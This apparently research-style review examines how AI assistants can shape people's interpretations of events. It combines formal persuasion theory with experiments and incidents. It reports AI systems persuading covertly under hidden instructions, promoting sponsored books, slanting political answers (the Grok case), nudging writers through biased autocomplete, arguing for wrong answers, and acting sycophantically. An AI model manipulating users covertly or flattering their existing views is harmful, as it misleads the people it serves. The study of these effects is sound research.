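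The theory predicts that persuasion has the largest effects where people's default interpretation explains events badly. Nobody could persuade American drivers that a red light means go, because the usual interpretation fits what they see almost perfectly. An unusually cold month fits poorly with the view that the planet is warming, which gives a persuader an opening to argue that warming has paused. Schwartzstein and Sunderam therefore expect a lot of persuasion around surprising events, such as a company's exceptionally good or bad year. If the same holds for AI narrators, they should have more influence over how people understand a market crash than how they understand traffic lights.

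Some people have no interpretation of their own, such as a patient who ignores a test result because they don't know how to read it. The theory treats this as a default interpretation with a fit close to zero, so almost any story fits better. These people are the easiest to mislead, but they may also gain the most from a narrator. On average, the true interpretation serves a receiver at least as well as either the default or a persuader's version. But a patient who gets a slightly biased account of a test result may still decide better than one who ignores it.

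Repeated advice can move a belief further than a single answer. In an example from the Schwartzstein and Sunderam appendix, there is a 40% chance that a coin always lands heads and a 60% chance that it always lands tails. It lands tails twice, and a persuader wants a listener to expect heads on the third toss. By default, the listener assumes that every toss uses the same coin, but the persuader can tell a story in which the earlier tosses are not evidence about the third. A persuader who speaks only once, after both tosses, can raise the listener's expectation of heads to 67%, which is 40% divided by 60%, the probability of two tails under the default assumption.

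A persuader who speaks after each toss can raise the listener's belief to 67% after the first. Another tails then has a fit of only 33% under the default, so the persuader can make the listener certain of heads. However, in a similar example about an entrepreneur's startups, a persuader whose first story changed the investor's prior did worse on average than one who spoke only once. Still, someone who asks the same assistant about each new event in a long-running story is in the coin listener's position, so the limit for a single answer understates how far their belief could move.

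### Competing narrators

In the theory, competition between AI companies limits how far a persuader can move people's beliefs, but it doesn't favour true stories over false ones.

With several persuaders, the receiver adopts whichever story fits best. A belief μ can last only if no persuader has both a reason and a way to change it. If the receiver will consider any story, this means that for every persuader j and every other belief μ′

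V_j(μ′) > V_j(μ) ⇒ Fit(μ′) ≤ Fit(μ)

- V_j(μ) is how much persuader j gains if the receiver ends up with belief μ.
- Fit(μ) is the fit of the best-fitting story that produces μ.

The belief's best story must also fit at least as well as the default. The best possible fit is one divided by movement, so beliefs close to the prior have an advantage. A story that leads back to the prior itself can have a fit of 1.

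The example of Pat and the investment fund, with its prior of 20%, shows what follows. Suppose Pat's default interpretation is correct.

| Account of the high returns | Chance of high returns if the fund is good | Chance if it is bad | Fit | Belief that the fund is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pat's default (true) | 75% | 25% | 35% | 43% |
| The broker's best story | 100% | 18.75% | 35% | 57% |
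| "Any fund would have done this" | 100% | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| The true conclusion, exaggerated | 100% | 33.3% | 46.7% | 43% |

A rival who wants to stop the sale can tell Pat that any fund would have had high returns last year. This story makes the returns look inevitable, so its fit is 1, and it leaves Pat's estimate at the prior of 20%. The broker can't counter it, because no other story fits as well. Schwartzstein and Sunderam prove that the prior is the only belief that can last whenever one persuader gains from higher estimates, another gains from lower ones, and the receiver will consider any story.

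Pat should be 43% sure that the fund is good. The broker alone would leave Pat 14 percentage points too optimistic, while competition leaves Pat 23 points too pessimistic. Competition prevents the bad investment, but Pat learns nothing from real evidence. Adding more persuaders does not reliably help. Even if Pat would keep the correct belief with one group of persuaders, a newcomer who prefers Pat's initial belief can move Pat away from the correct one.

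The last row of the table shows that an honest adviser is at a disadvantage, because a false account can protect the right belief better than the true one does. The true account has a fit of only 35%, which the broker can match with a story that takes Pat to 57%. If the adviser instead claims that good funds always have high returns and a third of bad ones do, Pat still reaches the right belief of 43%, because the ratio between the two chances is the same as in the true account. But the fit rises to 46.7%, and the broker can no longer take Pat above 43%.

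In the entrepreneur example, a persuader competing against the plain truth could push the forecast as high as 99%. Against someone willing to exaggerate in defence of the correct forecast of 57%, the persuader could reach only 76%. Schwartzstein and Sunderam give the example of a climate scientist who is handicapped by feeling obliged to say that some of the variation in temperature is noise. An AI assistant trained to state uncertainty honestly would have the same handicap against a less scrupulous rival.

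These results depend on the rivals having opposing aims. Two brokers who both earn a commission on the sale have no reason to tell Pat that any fund would have done well, so the 57% figure can last. Several AI systems with similar aims could act much like one narrator, so the number of companies is a poor guide to how much protection competition gives. Researchers would need to measure how similar the systems' answers are in practice.

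Competition between persuaders does not completely cancel the evidence when receivers consider only some stories. Schwartzstein and Sunderam also ran their coin-toss simulations, with the same limited set of stories, for two persuaders. One wanted a high estimate of the chance of heads and the other a low one. Competition pulled the receiver's estimate towards the prior of 50%, but not all the way. Facts with only one possible reading also continue to influence the receiver. If the unambiguous facts are bad news and the ambiguous ones are good, competing persuaders cancel out only the good news, and the receiver becomes too pessimistic.

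The order of the stories can matter too. Suppose a jury thinks a defendant is 40% likely to be guilty and will convict above 50%. The evidence comes in two halves. Under the jury's default interpretation, each half has a fit of 50% and favours neither guilt nor innocence. If the prosecution and defence argue at the same time, the jury stays at 40% and acquits. But if the prosecution speaks after the first half, it can raise the probability of guilt to 80%. When the defence speaks after the second half, it can at most double the probability of innocence from 20% to 40%, so the jury still thinks guilt is 60% likely and convicts.

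The first argument has this advantage only if it has time to change the jury's prior. A person who asks an AI assistant about an event, accepts its account, and consults another source days later would be in the equivalent position. Someone who reads two answers side by side is closer to a jury that hears both arguments at once.

### Different stories for different people

Unlike a newspaper, which has to print the same article for all its readers, a chatbot answers each user separately. Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that a persuader facing several receivers does better with private, tailored messages. Another version of the fund example shows why.

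Pat has a prior of 20% and a default with a fit of 35%, as before. A second investor, Oscar, has a prior of 40%. Oscar's default is that 64% of good funds and 64% of bad funds had high returns last year. Its fit is therefore 64%, and it leaves his belief at 40%. Each will invest if they are at least 50% sure that the fund is good.

The broker does best to say that good funds always have high returns. The remaining choice is q, how often the broker says bad funds have them.

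| | Story fits well enough if | Investor is at least 50% sure if | Values of q that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pat | 20% + 80% × q ≥ 35% | q ≤ 25% | 18.75% to 25% |
| Oscar | 40% + 60% × q ≥ 64% | q ≤ 66.7% | 40% to 66.7% |

The two ranges don't overlap. Oscar's default already explains the returns well, so to be convinced he needs a story in which high returns are common, even among bad funds. But high returns that common are weak evidence that a fund is good, and Pat started out too pessimistic to invest on weak evidence. With q at 40%, Pat finds the story convincing but ends up only 38% sure that the fund is good.

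Publishing both stories doesn't work either. Any story that would get Pat to invest has a fit of at most 40% for Pat, while any story that would get Oscar to invest has a fit of at least 52% for Pat. So Pat would adopt Oscar's story and not invest. The broker can make both sales only by telling each investor a different story in private.

A public story can even deter someone who would have invested without it. If Pat's prior were 25%, the default alone would raise Pat's belief to 50%, which is enough to invest. If Pat then heard the story meant for Oscar, with q at 40%, Pat would adopt it, fall to 45% and no longer invest.

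In this two-investor setting, one public story is enough if the investors share either the same prior or the same default. Private messages therefore help because people differ, and a narrator with a large and varied audience would gain the most from them. It is uncertain whether private messages make much difference in practice. Tailoring added little in the large experiments on political persuasion, but those experiments did not test causal stories fitted, like the broker's, to each person's default interpretation.

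### Interpretations fixed in advance

In the models discussed so far, persuaders choose their stories after seeing the data, but a developer trains an AI system long before knowing what its users will see. In *Tailored Stories*, Aina (2024) asks how much a persuader can achieve by supplying interpretations in advance, without ever learning what the receiver observes.

A single story cannot raise a belief under every outcome. If high returns are a good sign, low returns must be a bad one. But a persuader can offer several stories and let the facts determine which one the receiver adopts. In one of Aina's examples, a financial adviser wants clients to bet that the stock market will rise, but doesn't know whether their private impressions of its past performance are good or bad. The adviser tells every client two stories, one in which the market always continues its past trend and one in which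 it always reverses.

| Client's prior that the market will rise | Past performance the client saw | Story with the better fit | Resulting belief that the market will rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | Good | The trend continues | 100% |
| 70% | Bad | The trend reverses | 100% |
| 30% | Good | The trend reverses | 0% |
| 30% | Bad | The trend continues | 0% |

In every row, the winning story has a fit of 70% and the other 30%. Optimists who saw good results find it natural for a rise to follow them, while those who saw bad results find a reversal more natural. Both become certain of the rise they already expected. Pessimists use the same two stories to become certain of the opposite.

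There is a limit on what such a set of stories can do. Suppose the persuader prepares one story for each possible observation s. For that story to win when s occurs, it must fit s at least as well as the other stories do. The probabilities that any single story gives to all the possible observations add up to 1, because one of them has to happen. So the fits of the winning stories must add up to at least 1. No story can fit better than one divided by the movement it produces, which gives the condition

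Σ_s 1 / movement_s ≥ 1

Aina proves that an adviser can produce any set of beliefs that meets this condition, as long as the receiver has no default. But the adviser can't make the pessimists certain of a rise after both good and bad results. A story that moves them from 30% to 100% after bad results has a fit of at most 30%. The story for good results must then have a fit of at least 70%, so it can raise their belief to at most 43%.

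The limit loosens as the number of possible observations grows. With n possible observations, a persuader can produce any beliefs in a receiver who gives every possible state of the world a prior of at least 1/n. With two observations and two states, this condition requires a prior of exactly 50% on each state, while with a hundred observations, a prior of at least 1% on each state is enough.

If the receiver does have a default, each belief is subject to the same limit as when the persuader sees the data first. The persuader then loses nothing by committing in advance, but may have to design the stories more carefully, because the receiver can adopt a story meant for one observation after seeing a different one.

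An AI developer is only partly in this position. Training settles in advance how an assistant will tend to interpret events, but the assistant can read what a user tells it and offer only the story that suits those facts. Unlike the financial adviser's stories, its stories then don't have to compete with one another. Aina's model fits better when an assistant gives general advice that users apply later, such as what would count as a sign of a rigged election or a failing company. In that model, a narrator could have a lot of influence even if it never learned what its users later saw.

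### Why the same stories can divide people

The two investment stories drive optimists and pessimists apart even though everyone hears the same thing. Aina proves that this happens whenever there are two states, two possible observations, and two stories that give each observation opposite meanings. People with priors above a certain threshold raise their beliefs whatever they observe, and people with priors below it lower theirs.

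Aina applies this to the 2020 US presidential election. Voters had heard before the election both that the system was fair and that it was rigged. In polls before the vote, Democrats were 10.9 percentage points more likely than Republicans to be confident that their own vote would be counted accurately. Afterwards the gap was 51.7 points. This fits the theory, since most people on each side had expected their own candidate to win. But it isn't strong evidence for the theory, because supporters of losing candidates have also lost confidence after other elections, and party loyalty would produce a similar pattern. The gap in 2020 was much wider than in earlier elections, and Aina suggests this may be because the stories of fraud had spread so widely.

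Competition returns beliefs to the prior in Schwartzstein and Sunderam's model because each persuader sees the data and can answer with a story that makes the data look inevitable. Beliefs can polarize in Aina's example because the stories are fixed and neither makes the data look inevitable. Aina leaves open what would happen if several uncoordinated persuaders with different aims all had to choose their stories in advance. This case may be the closest to a market with a few AI developers.

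*The perils of a coherent narrative* (Ispano, 2023) shows that requiring a narrator to commit to one consistent story, as a safeguard, can backfire. In Ispano's model, people know how often each kind of news occurs and accept any story that gets those frequencies right. Under Schwartzstein and Sunderam's rule, they instead choose the story that fits best.

Suppose an investment is good 40% of the time, and news about it is accurate 75% of the time. Someone who reads the news correctly invests only after good news and is right 75% of the time. If a persuader who wants them to invest can explain each piece of news after it arrives, the investor always invests and is right 40% of the time. If the persuader has to commit to one coherent story beforehand, it can't make all news look good. Bad news is more common (55% of the time), so the persuader does best with a story in which bad news signals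 a good investment. The investor then invests only after bad news and is right 25% of the time.

The requirement does help investors in other cases, such as when the news is too unreliable to act on. But the example suggests that checking whether an AI assistant interprets the same facts consistently can't replace checking whether its interpretation is right.

### How AI users may differ from the theory's receivers

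The theory assumes that receivers can't come up with stories themselves, but AI users can ask for them. Someone who doubts an assistant's account of a market crash can request three others, or ask for the best case against it. The limit on how far beliefs can move still holds, because an extra story can only raise the fit that the winning story has to reach. But when a user asks for the strongest case on each side, the stories compete, and the theory predicts that the user will underreact to the evidence. In the fund example, Pat would adopt the story that "any fund would have done this" and go back to 20%.

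A false story that fits the data well is also hard to correct. Schwartzstein and Sunderam point out that investors who see false patterns in share prices are hard to convince that prices are unpredictable, because the patterns fit so well. AI could give many more people a default explanation that is false but fits well. But an assistant may argue half-heartedly against its first answer, or a user may keep asking until they get a story they like, and the theory covers neither case.

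Users may also be wary of a company's chatbot, or give some weight to every story they hear instead of picking one. Schwartzstein and Sunderam have worked out both cases for a single persuader. If a receiver reduces the fit of a self-interested persuader's story by a share σ, the highest belief the persuader can produce falls to

(1 − σ) × prior / default fit

For a receiver who weights every story by its fit, and a question with two possible answers, the highest belief in a state ω is

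μ₀(ω) × (1 + π_d(h | ω)) / (μ₀(ω) + Pr(h | d, μ₀))

Here μ₀(ω) is the prior, π_d(h | ω) is the probability of the data h in state ω under the default, and Pr(h | d, μ₀) is the default's fit. The table applies these formulas to Pat for high returns and for the rarer "very high" returns, which the default fits poorly.

| How Pat treats the broker's story | Highest belief after high returns (default fit 35%) | Highest belief after very high returns (default fit 7%) |
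|---|---|---|
| Adopts the story with the better fit | 57% | 100% |
| Reduces the story's fit by 20% | 46% | 100% |
| Averages the story with the default | 64% | 85% |

Scepticism prevents the sale after high returns but not after very high ones, so persuaders still have their best opportunity after surprising events. To be sceptical, people must also recognize when a narrator stands to gain from what they believe, which is harder with an assistant that usually seems helpful than with a broker on commission.

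After high returns, Pat is easier to mislead by averaging across stories than by picking the best one. If Pat picked the best story, Pat would reject the claim that high returns prove the fund is good, because the default fits better. Averaging gives that claim 36% of the weight, enough to bring Pat's belief to 64%. When the default fits badly, averaging helps, because the default keeps some influence. Aina shows that the limit on stories chosen in advance also applies to receivers who average.

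Schwartzstein and Sunderam did not extend these two cases to rival persuaders, but the fund example illustrates what averaging would do. The broker does best by claiming that high returns prove the fund is good, and the rival by claiming that they prove it is bad. Averaging both claims with the default puts Pat at 26%, above the prior but well below the correct 43%. Competition would therefore weaken the effect of the evidence without removing it. The investor experiments described earlier also suggest a partial effect, since participants moved only gradually towards better-fitting stories.

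Neither version of the theory allows for people also learning to discount an assistant's explanations because they are given after the fact. If people did learn this, narrators would mislead them less than the theory predicts, but the existing results don't show how much less.

The theory also assumes that every persuader wants to move beliefs in a particular direction. This is true of brokers and of AI systems instructed to sell a fund or promote a candidate, but a general-purpose assistant may have no such aim. The limit on how far beliefs can move still applies to such an assistant, because it depends only on the receiver. However, the prediction that one narrator will push everyone the same way no longer holds, and neither does the prediction about rivals with opposing interests. For example, a sycophantic assistant may push each user further towards what that user already thinks.

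A narrator with no aim of its own could still affect how people learn. Suppose developers train an assistant on users' approval, and users approve of whichever explanation fits best. The assistant will then tend to give explanations that make whatever happened look inevitable. These explanations have a fit of 1 and leave beliefs at the prior, which is the same outcome that competition produces, even though the assistant has no rival. If this happened on a large scale, people's opinions might hardly change. They would respond less to new evidence while feeling that they understood it, and a survey that measured only shifts in opinion would miss the effect.

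## Evidence on whether AI systems are shifting people's worldviews

Evidence that AI systems are shifting people's worldviews would have to show that people explain events differently, on many topics, long after ordinary use of an assistant. A change of mind about one policy after one conversation is not enough, because the person may still see the world much as before. The evidence would also have to show that the assistant's interpretations caused the change, since heavy users may have held different views to begin with, and the news changes people's minds too. No published study appears to meet all of these conditions, but researchers have tested several of them separately.

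### Who uses AI assistants, and for what

OpenAI announced in 2026 that its models had more than one billion active users, up from 900 million a week in late February (CTV News). Alphabet said in October that Google's Gemini app had passed one billion monthly users (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). Many people use both, so adding the figures would overstate the total. Earlier in the year, OpenAI said that people spent four times as much time with ChatGPT as with all other AI apps combined, which would be about 80% of all time spent on AI apps.

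These numbers matter here only because many people ask AI systems for interpretations. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sorted about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had sent to GPT-4. About 24% asked the model to explain a concept and 23% asked for analysis or interpretation, with some requests counted in both groups.

Political questions are rarer. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for a week in September 2026, shortly before the US midterm elections. About 5.75% of US conversations with Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% concerned elections or voting.

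*Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,499 eligible voters conducted just after the UK's 2024 general election. An estimated 13% had used a chatbot to research politics or current affairs before the vote. When asked where they got their political information, 9% named chatbots and 54% named television. Chatbots have many more users now, but most people still hear about politics from other sources as well.

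### How alike the answers are

Having several AI companies offers little protection against a shared mistake if their assistants all give the same account of an event. Jiang and colleagues gave 25 language models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. A program converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. On a scale with a maximum of 1, two models' answers to the same request had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

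Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that unrelated requests are a poor comparison because two answers to the same request share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary even when their ideas differ. Using Jiang and colleagues' data, they found that pairs with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, typically scored 0.70 to 0.72 for similarity. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs scored above 0.8, compared with 61% of all same-request pairs in one of the original tests. The models do repeat one another's ideas, but less than the original results suggest.

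It is also unclear whether people's metaphors would be more varied. In Schaeffer and colleagues' test, 15 newer models wrote 750 metaphors about time, and 80.5% of these involved a river, but people have compared time to a river since antiquity. The researchers collected a few human answers for comparison but left them out because they suspected that AI had written most of them.

A metaphor also differs from an explanation of a recession, and neither paper measured whether assistants name the same causes for the same event. The theory's predictions about competing narrators depend on whether they do. On political questions, at least one assistant behaves differently from the rest. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) asked about gun control at the end of conversations about abortion, and only the answers from Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, mirrored the user's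 identity on abortion.

### What a provider can change

The best-documented case of an owner changing what a chatbot tells people about public events also involves Grok. In June 2025 a user on X complained that Grok was too progressive because it had said that right-wing violence in the United States "tends to be more deadly", a claim that several studies support. Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. By 6 July, xAI had instructed Grok to give "politically incorrect" answers.

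The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes a test in which the newspaper put 41 political questions to Grok under instructions that xAI had used at different times. Asked whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to answer under the May instructions, but under those of 6 July it said that the left "has been associated with more violent incidents". By 11 July, new instructions had moved its answers to the right on more than half of the questions, though it still leaned left on social topics such as abortion. A version for businesses, which ran without these instructions, gave much more neutral answers.

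The June answer compared how deadly the violence was, while the July answer counted incidents. Changing the measure can change which side looks worse, even when the record is the same. Such a change is close to what Schwartzstein and Sunderam mean by a new interpretation, whether or not Grok's count was right.

These changes were crude enough for users to notice, but subtler ones would be harder to spot. In May 2025, an xAI employee added an instruction that led Grok to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and xAI soon disabled the instruction. In July, Grok praised Hitler, and xAI apologized and temporarily withdrew the "politically incorrect" instruction. The newspaper's test measured Grok's answers, not its users' beliefs, so it is unknown how many people Grok persuaded.

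A provider's influence can also spread through other AI systems. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) examines Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by xAI's language model. AI systems had cited Grokipedia about 356,000 times by March 2026, five months after its launch.

Providers may have commercial motives too. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book from a Kindle catalogue, using either a search engine or a chatbot. The chatbots ran on five recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers had randomly chosen a fifth of the books to be "sponsored".

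| How the system promoted sponsored books | People who chose one | Accuracy at naming promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, listing them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, showing them first with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

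In the last column, anyone who noticed no promotion scores zero. Position on the page had little effect on how many people chose a sponsored book, but persuasion by the chatbot nearly tripled the share who did. The warning and labels did not significantly change people's choices. When offered a dollar instead of their book, people who had talked to a persuasive chatbot were about as likely as others to keep the book. Most of those who kept it did so again after learning about the promotion.

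Choosing a free book is a small decision, and many readers would be happy with any of several titles. The participants had also come to the chatbot for a recommendation, so it had a chance to influence their choice in every conversation, while a provider that wants to change political views has to wait for a suitable conversation.

### Writing with a biased assistant

An AI system can influence people without openly arguing with them. In an early experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, more than 1,500 people wrote about whether social media is good for society, some with a writing assistant whose suggestions favoured one side. Those with the assistant were twice as likely as those without it to write in agreement with it, and most did not notice its bias (AIhub, 2023).

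Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues followed this up with two more experiments in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, published in *Science Advances* in 2026. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, describes both. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in schools. Some received pro-testing suggestions from GPT-3.5, each about 24 words long, which they could accept by pressing tab. On a five-point scale, their attitudes afterwards were almost half a point closer to the assistant's position than those of people who wrote alone.

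Another group read the AI's arguments as a list before writing. The list shifted attitudes less than the suggestions did, so the arguments alone do not explain the whole shift. Attitudes also shifted among the roughly 30% of people who accepted no suggestions, which is evidence that seeing them was enough. This evidence is weaker because these people chose not to accept any and may have differed from the others beforehand.

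The second experiment used a GPT-4 assistant and measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The views of people who wrote with the assistant moved towards its position, while those of people who wrote without it did not. Telling people about the assistant's bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the shift.

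Schwartzstein and Sunderam's theory describes people evaluating an interpretation that someone else proposes, so it doesn't cover this effect. In these experiments, people may have changed their attitudes to match what they had just written, or inferred their attitudes from it. The suggestions may also have made one side's arguments easier to recall. The experiments were not designed to separate these explanations, and they measured only short-term effects.

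### Lasting effects and everyday use

Costello, Pennycook and Rand found in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024) that a conversation with a chatbot arguing against a conspiracy theory reduced belief in it by about 20% on average, and that the reduction was still there two months later. The chatbot was arguing for the truth, however. False beliefs that a chatbot teaches might last as long, or they might fade as people run into facts that contradict them.

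Velez and colleagues ran the most realistic test so far of whether a provider could quietly change its users' views. They built their own chatbot, with web search and a voice mode, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for another eight weeks. One group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's existing view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups used the chatbot without these instructions, and one of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

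The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and it is relevant to everyday conversations about money and work. They measured changes in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's opinions differ.

| Type of persuasion | Change in attitude (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Hidden arguments, everyone in the group | 0.034 |
| Hidden arguments, estimate for people who received at least one | 0.068 |
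| One open conversation | 0.36 |

The hidden arguments moved opinions by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale, and the open conversation moved them by 0.49. On a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, this amounts to a 1-percentage-point shift in support from the hidden arguments (not statistically significant) and a 21-point shift from the open conversation.

The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations, and 40% of the group never saw a mention, even though the researchers tried to increase exposure during the study. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen a mention, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page.

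The rarity of the arguments doesn't fully explain the small effect, because the effect was also small among people who received them. People whose earlier conversations had offered more openings received more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest openings, but their opinions moved no further. The hidden arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

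Timing probably accounts for some of the tenfold difference. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, whereas many people had seen their last hidden argument days or weeks before the final survey. The estimated effect of receiving an argument was 0.14 among people whose conversations had offered an opening in the last 24 hours, and 0.087 when the researchers counted openings from the last seven days. They warn against reading these figures as causal, but the pattern is consistent with an effect that fades.

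An earlier test on the same platform found an effect in the same direction. Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that was either favourable towards it or balanced. The favourable chatbot shifted attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.101 remained three weeks later.

Hidden persuasion also had a downside for the provider. People in the hidden-persuasion group were slightly more likely to find the chatbot biased, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They sent about as many messages as the others, but the researchers were paying them to have at least ten conversations a week.

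This is good evidence that a provider would struggle to change many people's minds about one policy by adding an undisclosed instruction. It is weaker evidence about worldviews. A general slant, such as a habit of blaming governments for economic problems, could affect answers on many subjects, so its influence would not depend on users raising one topic. Velez and colleagues point out that outside auditors would also have more chances to detect a broad political slant. Because all three groups used a chatbot, comparing them would not reveal any effect that ordinary chatbots have on everyone.

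Logs of everyday conversations cover more topics and longer periods. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) notes that these logs are realistic but not designed to show what caused a change in behaviour. A user who grows more suspicious of doctors over a year of conversations may have picked up that suspicion from the assistant or from a bad experience at a hospital.

### The optimistic reading

AI systems that influence beliefs could also improve them. Stafford argues in *Language models are persuasive* that recent experiments are good news because models persuade mainly with evidence and arguments, while psychological tricks add little. If people respond to facts, an accurate assistant should leave them better informed. Stafford also expects people to stop trusting assistants that turn out to be unreliable.

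Luettgau and colleagues asked 1,147 people in the UK to research political topics such as climate change and immigration, using either a chatbot or an internet search. Both methods increased belief in true statements and reduced belief in false ones, with no detectable difference between them. The chatbot took slightly less time. In a separate experiment with 1,711 people, instructing GPT-4o to be persuasive or sycophantic made no detectable difference to these changes in belief.

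The study's estimate is too imprecise to show that the chatbot and the search engine were equally effective, as the researchers describe them. Doing research with either tool improved people's ability to tell true statements from false ones by 0.26 on the study's scale. The plausible range for the chatbot's additional effect is −0.09 to +0.13, so the chatbot could have been anywhere from a third less effective than the search engine to 50% more effective. The result still makes it unlikely that ordinary chatbots were much worse than search engines for this kind of question.

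The main problem with the optimistic reading is that people respond to what looks like evidence. Stafford acknowledges a pessimistic version, in which each side uses its models to find or invent facts that support its position, but expects false claims to erode trust. This sometimes happens, as it did in the quiz where Claude argued for wrong answers. In the conspiracy experiments, however, trust in AI rose after misleading conversations. An assistant that misleads with accurate facts may not lose trust either.

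### Comparing the evidence with the theory

In the conspiracy experiments, one participant's belief rose from 49% to 99%. This is compatible with the theory if the default interpretation fitted the known facts badly enough, but nobody measured that default. Almost any rise in belief is then compatible with the theory, because one can always assume a bad enough fit. The AI also supplied new claims, so the case doesn't cleanly test whether interpretation alone can persuade.

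The field experiment is a poor test for a similar reason. In the theory, a persuader who speaks after each new event can move a belief further than one who speaks once. Velez and colleagues' weekly surveys found no sign that the effect grew over time, but their chatbot made brief, scattered remarks about a policy and did not reinterpret a series of events. These studies also don't test the prediction that competing narrators make people respond less to new evidence.

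A well-controlled test would give everyone the same facts and measure what they believed beforehand. Suppose participants learn that 30% of a company's machines are faulty and then see one machine's warning light. They also read notes by an engineer, who might be mistaken, reporting that the light shows red in 60% of tests and green in 40%, whether or not the machine is faulty. On this default interpretation, the light is no evidence of a fault, so participants should still think there is a 30% chance that the machine is faulty.

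An AI system would then argue, without adding any facts, that the colour of the light points to a fault. The theory predicts that this explanation can raise belief in a fault to at most 50% after a red light (30% divided by 60%) and 75% after a green one (30% divided by 40%). Other participants would see the AI's conclusion either without reasons or with an equally long and fluent explanation that fitted the result badly. If the well-fitting explanation worked no better than these, fit would not be what persuades people. If belief regularly rose above 50% after a red light, the predicted limit would be wrong.

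Testing for a change in worldview would take much longer. Researchers could randomly assign volunteers to one of two assistants for six months. Both would report the same facts, but one would tend to explain events by individual choices and the other by laws and institutions. A third group would use no AI. Months later, everyone would explain and forecast new events on subjects they had never discussed with an assistant. A difference between the first two groups would have to come from the interpretations, and comparing them with the third group would show any effect that both assistants had. The third group may be the hardest to recruit, since its members would have to give up AI for most of a year.

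## Interventions against overreliance on persuasive explanations

Long-term effects on people's worldviews are hard to measure, but experiments can easily produce overreliance on a single wrong answer, and researchers have tested many ways to reduce it. The main difficulty is that people who become more careful about wrong advice often reject correct advice too.

### Slowing people down

Some hospitals use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to make doctors reconsider before they settle on a diagnosis. Psychologists call these cognitive forcing functions. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested whether they reduce overreliance on AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*.

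The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to remove from each to cut carbohydrates, and what to replace it with. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to remove in 75% of the meals. In the ordinary designs, people saw its suggestions at once, with figures for the carbohydrates saved and the similarity in flavour. The researchers compared these with three forcing designs, in which people made their own choice before seeing the suggestion, waited 30 seconds for it, or saw it only if they clicked a button.

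When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed it 64% of the time with the ordinary designs and 48% with the forcing designs. They found the right ingredient 27% of the time with the forcing designs, up from 8% with the ordinary ones. But people without AI found it 49% of the time in the same meals, so the forcing designs recovered less than half of the lost accuracy.

Across the meals, people found the right ingredient about equally often with the ordinary designs (56%) and with forcing (57%). Since the AI was wrong in a quarter of the meals, these averages imply that accuracy when the AI was right fell from about 72% with the ordinary designs to 67% with forcing. People also considered the forcing designs more complex and gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most.

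Buçinca and colleagues report that cognitive forcing helped people who enjoy demanding thinking more than it helped everyone else, but this depends on the measure. When the AI was wrong, the share who chose both the right ingredient and its best replacement rose from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy demanding thinking, and from 3% to 6% among everyone else. The share who chose the right ingredient, whatever replacement they picked, rose by similar amounts, from 8% to 29% in the first group and from 9% to 26% in the second.

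*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to longer AI output. In the experiment, 214 people reviewed plans and drafts that GPT-4o had written for office tasks. Three of the five plans contained a deliberate mistake, such as a missing step. Some participants had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, some had to consider what would happen if an important step changed, some did both, and a control group did neither.

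According to the abstract, the questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most effectively. People who answered them accepted flawed work less often than people who answered the what-if questions, but neither group differed significantly from the control group. In an analysis that adjusts for differences between people and tasks, the four groups' accuracy also ranks in exactly the opposite order from the raw figures, and accuracy is higher on flawed plans instead of lower. A single error, such as swapping right and wrong answers in the analysis, could explain both reversals. Until Ghosh and colleagues resolve these discrepancies, the experiment is weak evidence for or against either kind of question.

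### Turning answers into questions

An AI system can also ask a question that helps people find the flaw in an argument themselves. Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning*, a page of design advice, gives the example of someone who argues that government action can't bring about equality of opportunity because Britain's 2010 Equality Bill was repealed. The AI asks whether one bill's failure means that other government actions would fail too, rather than calling the argument invalid.

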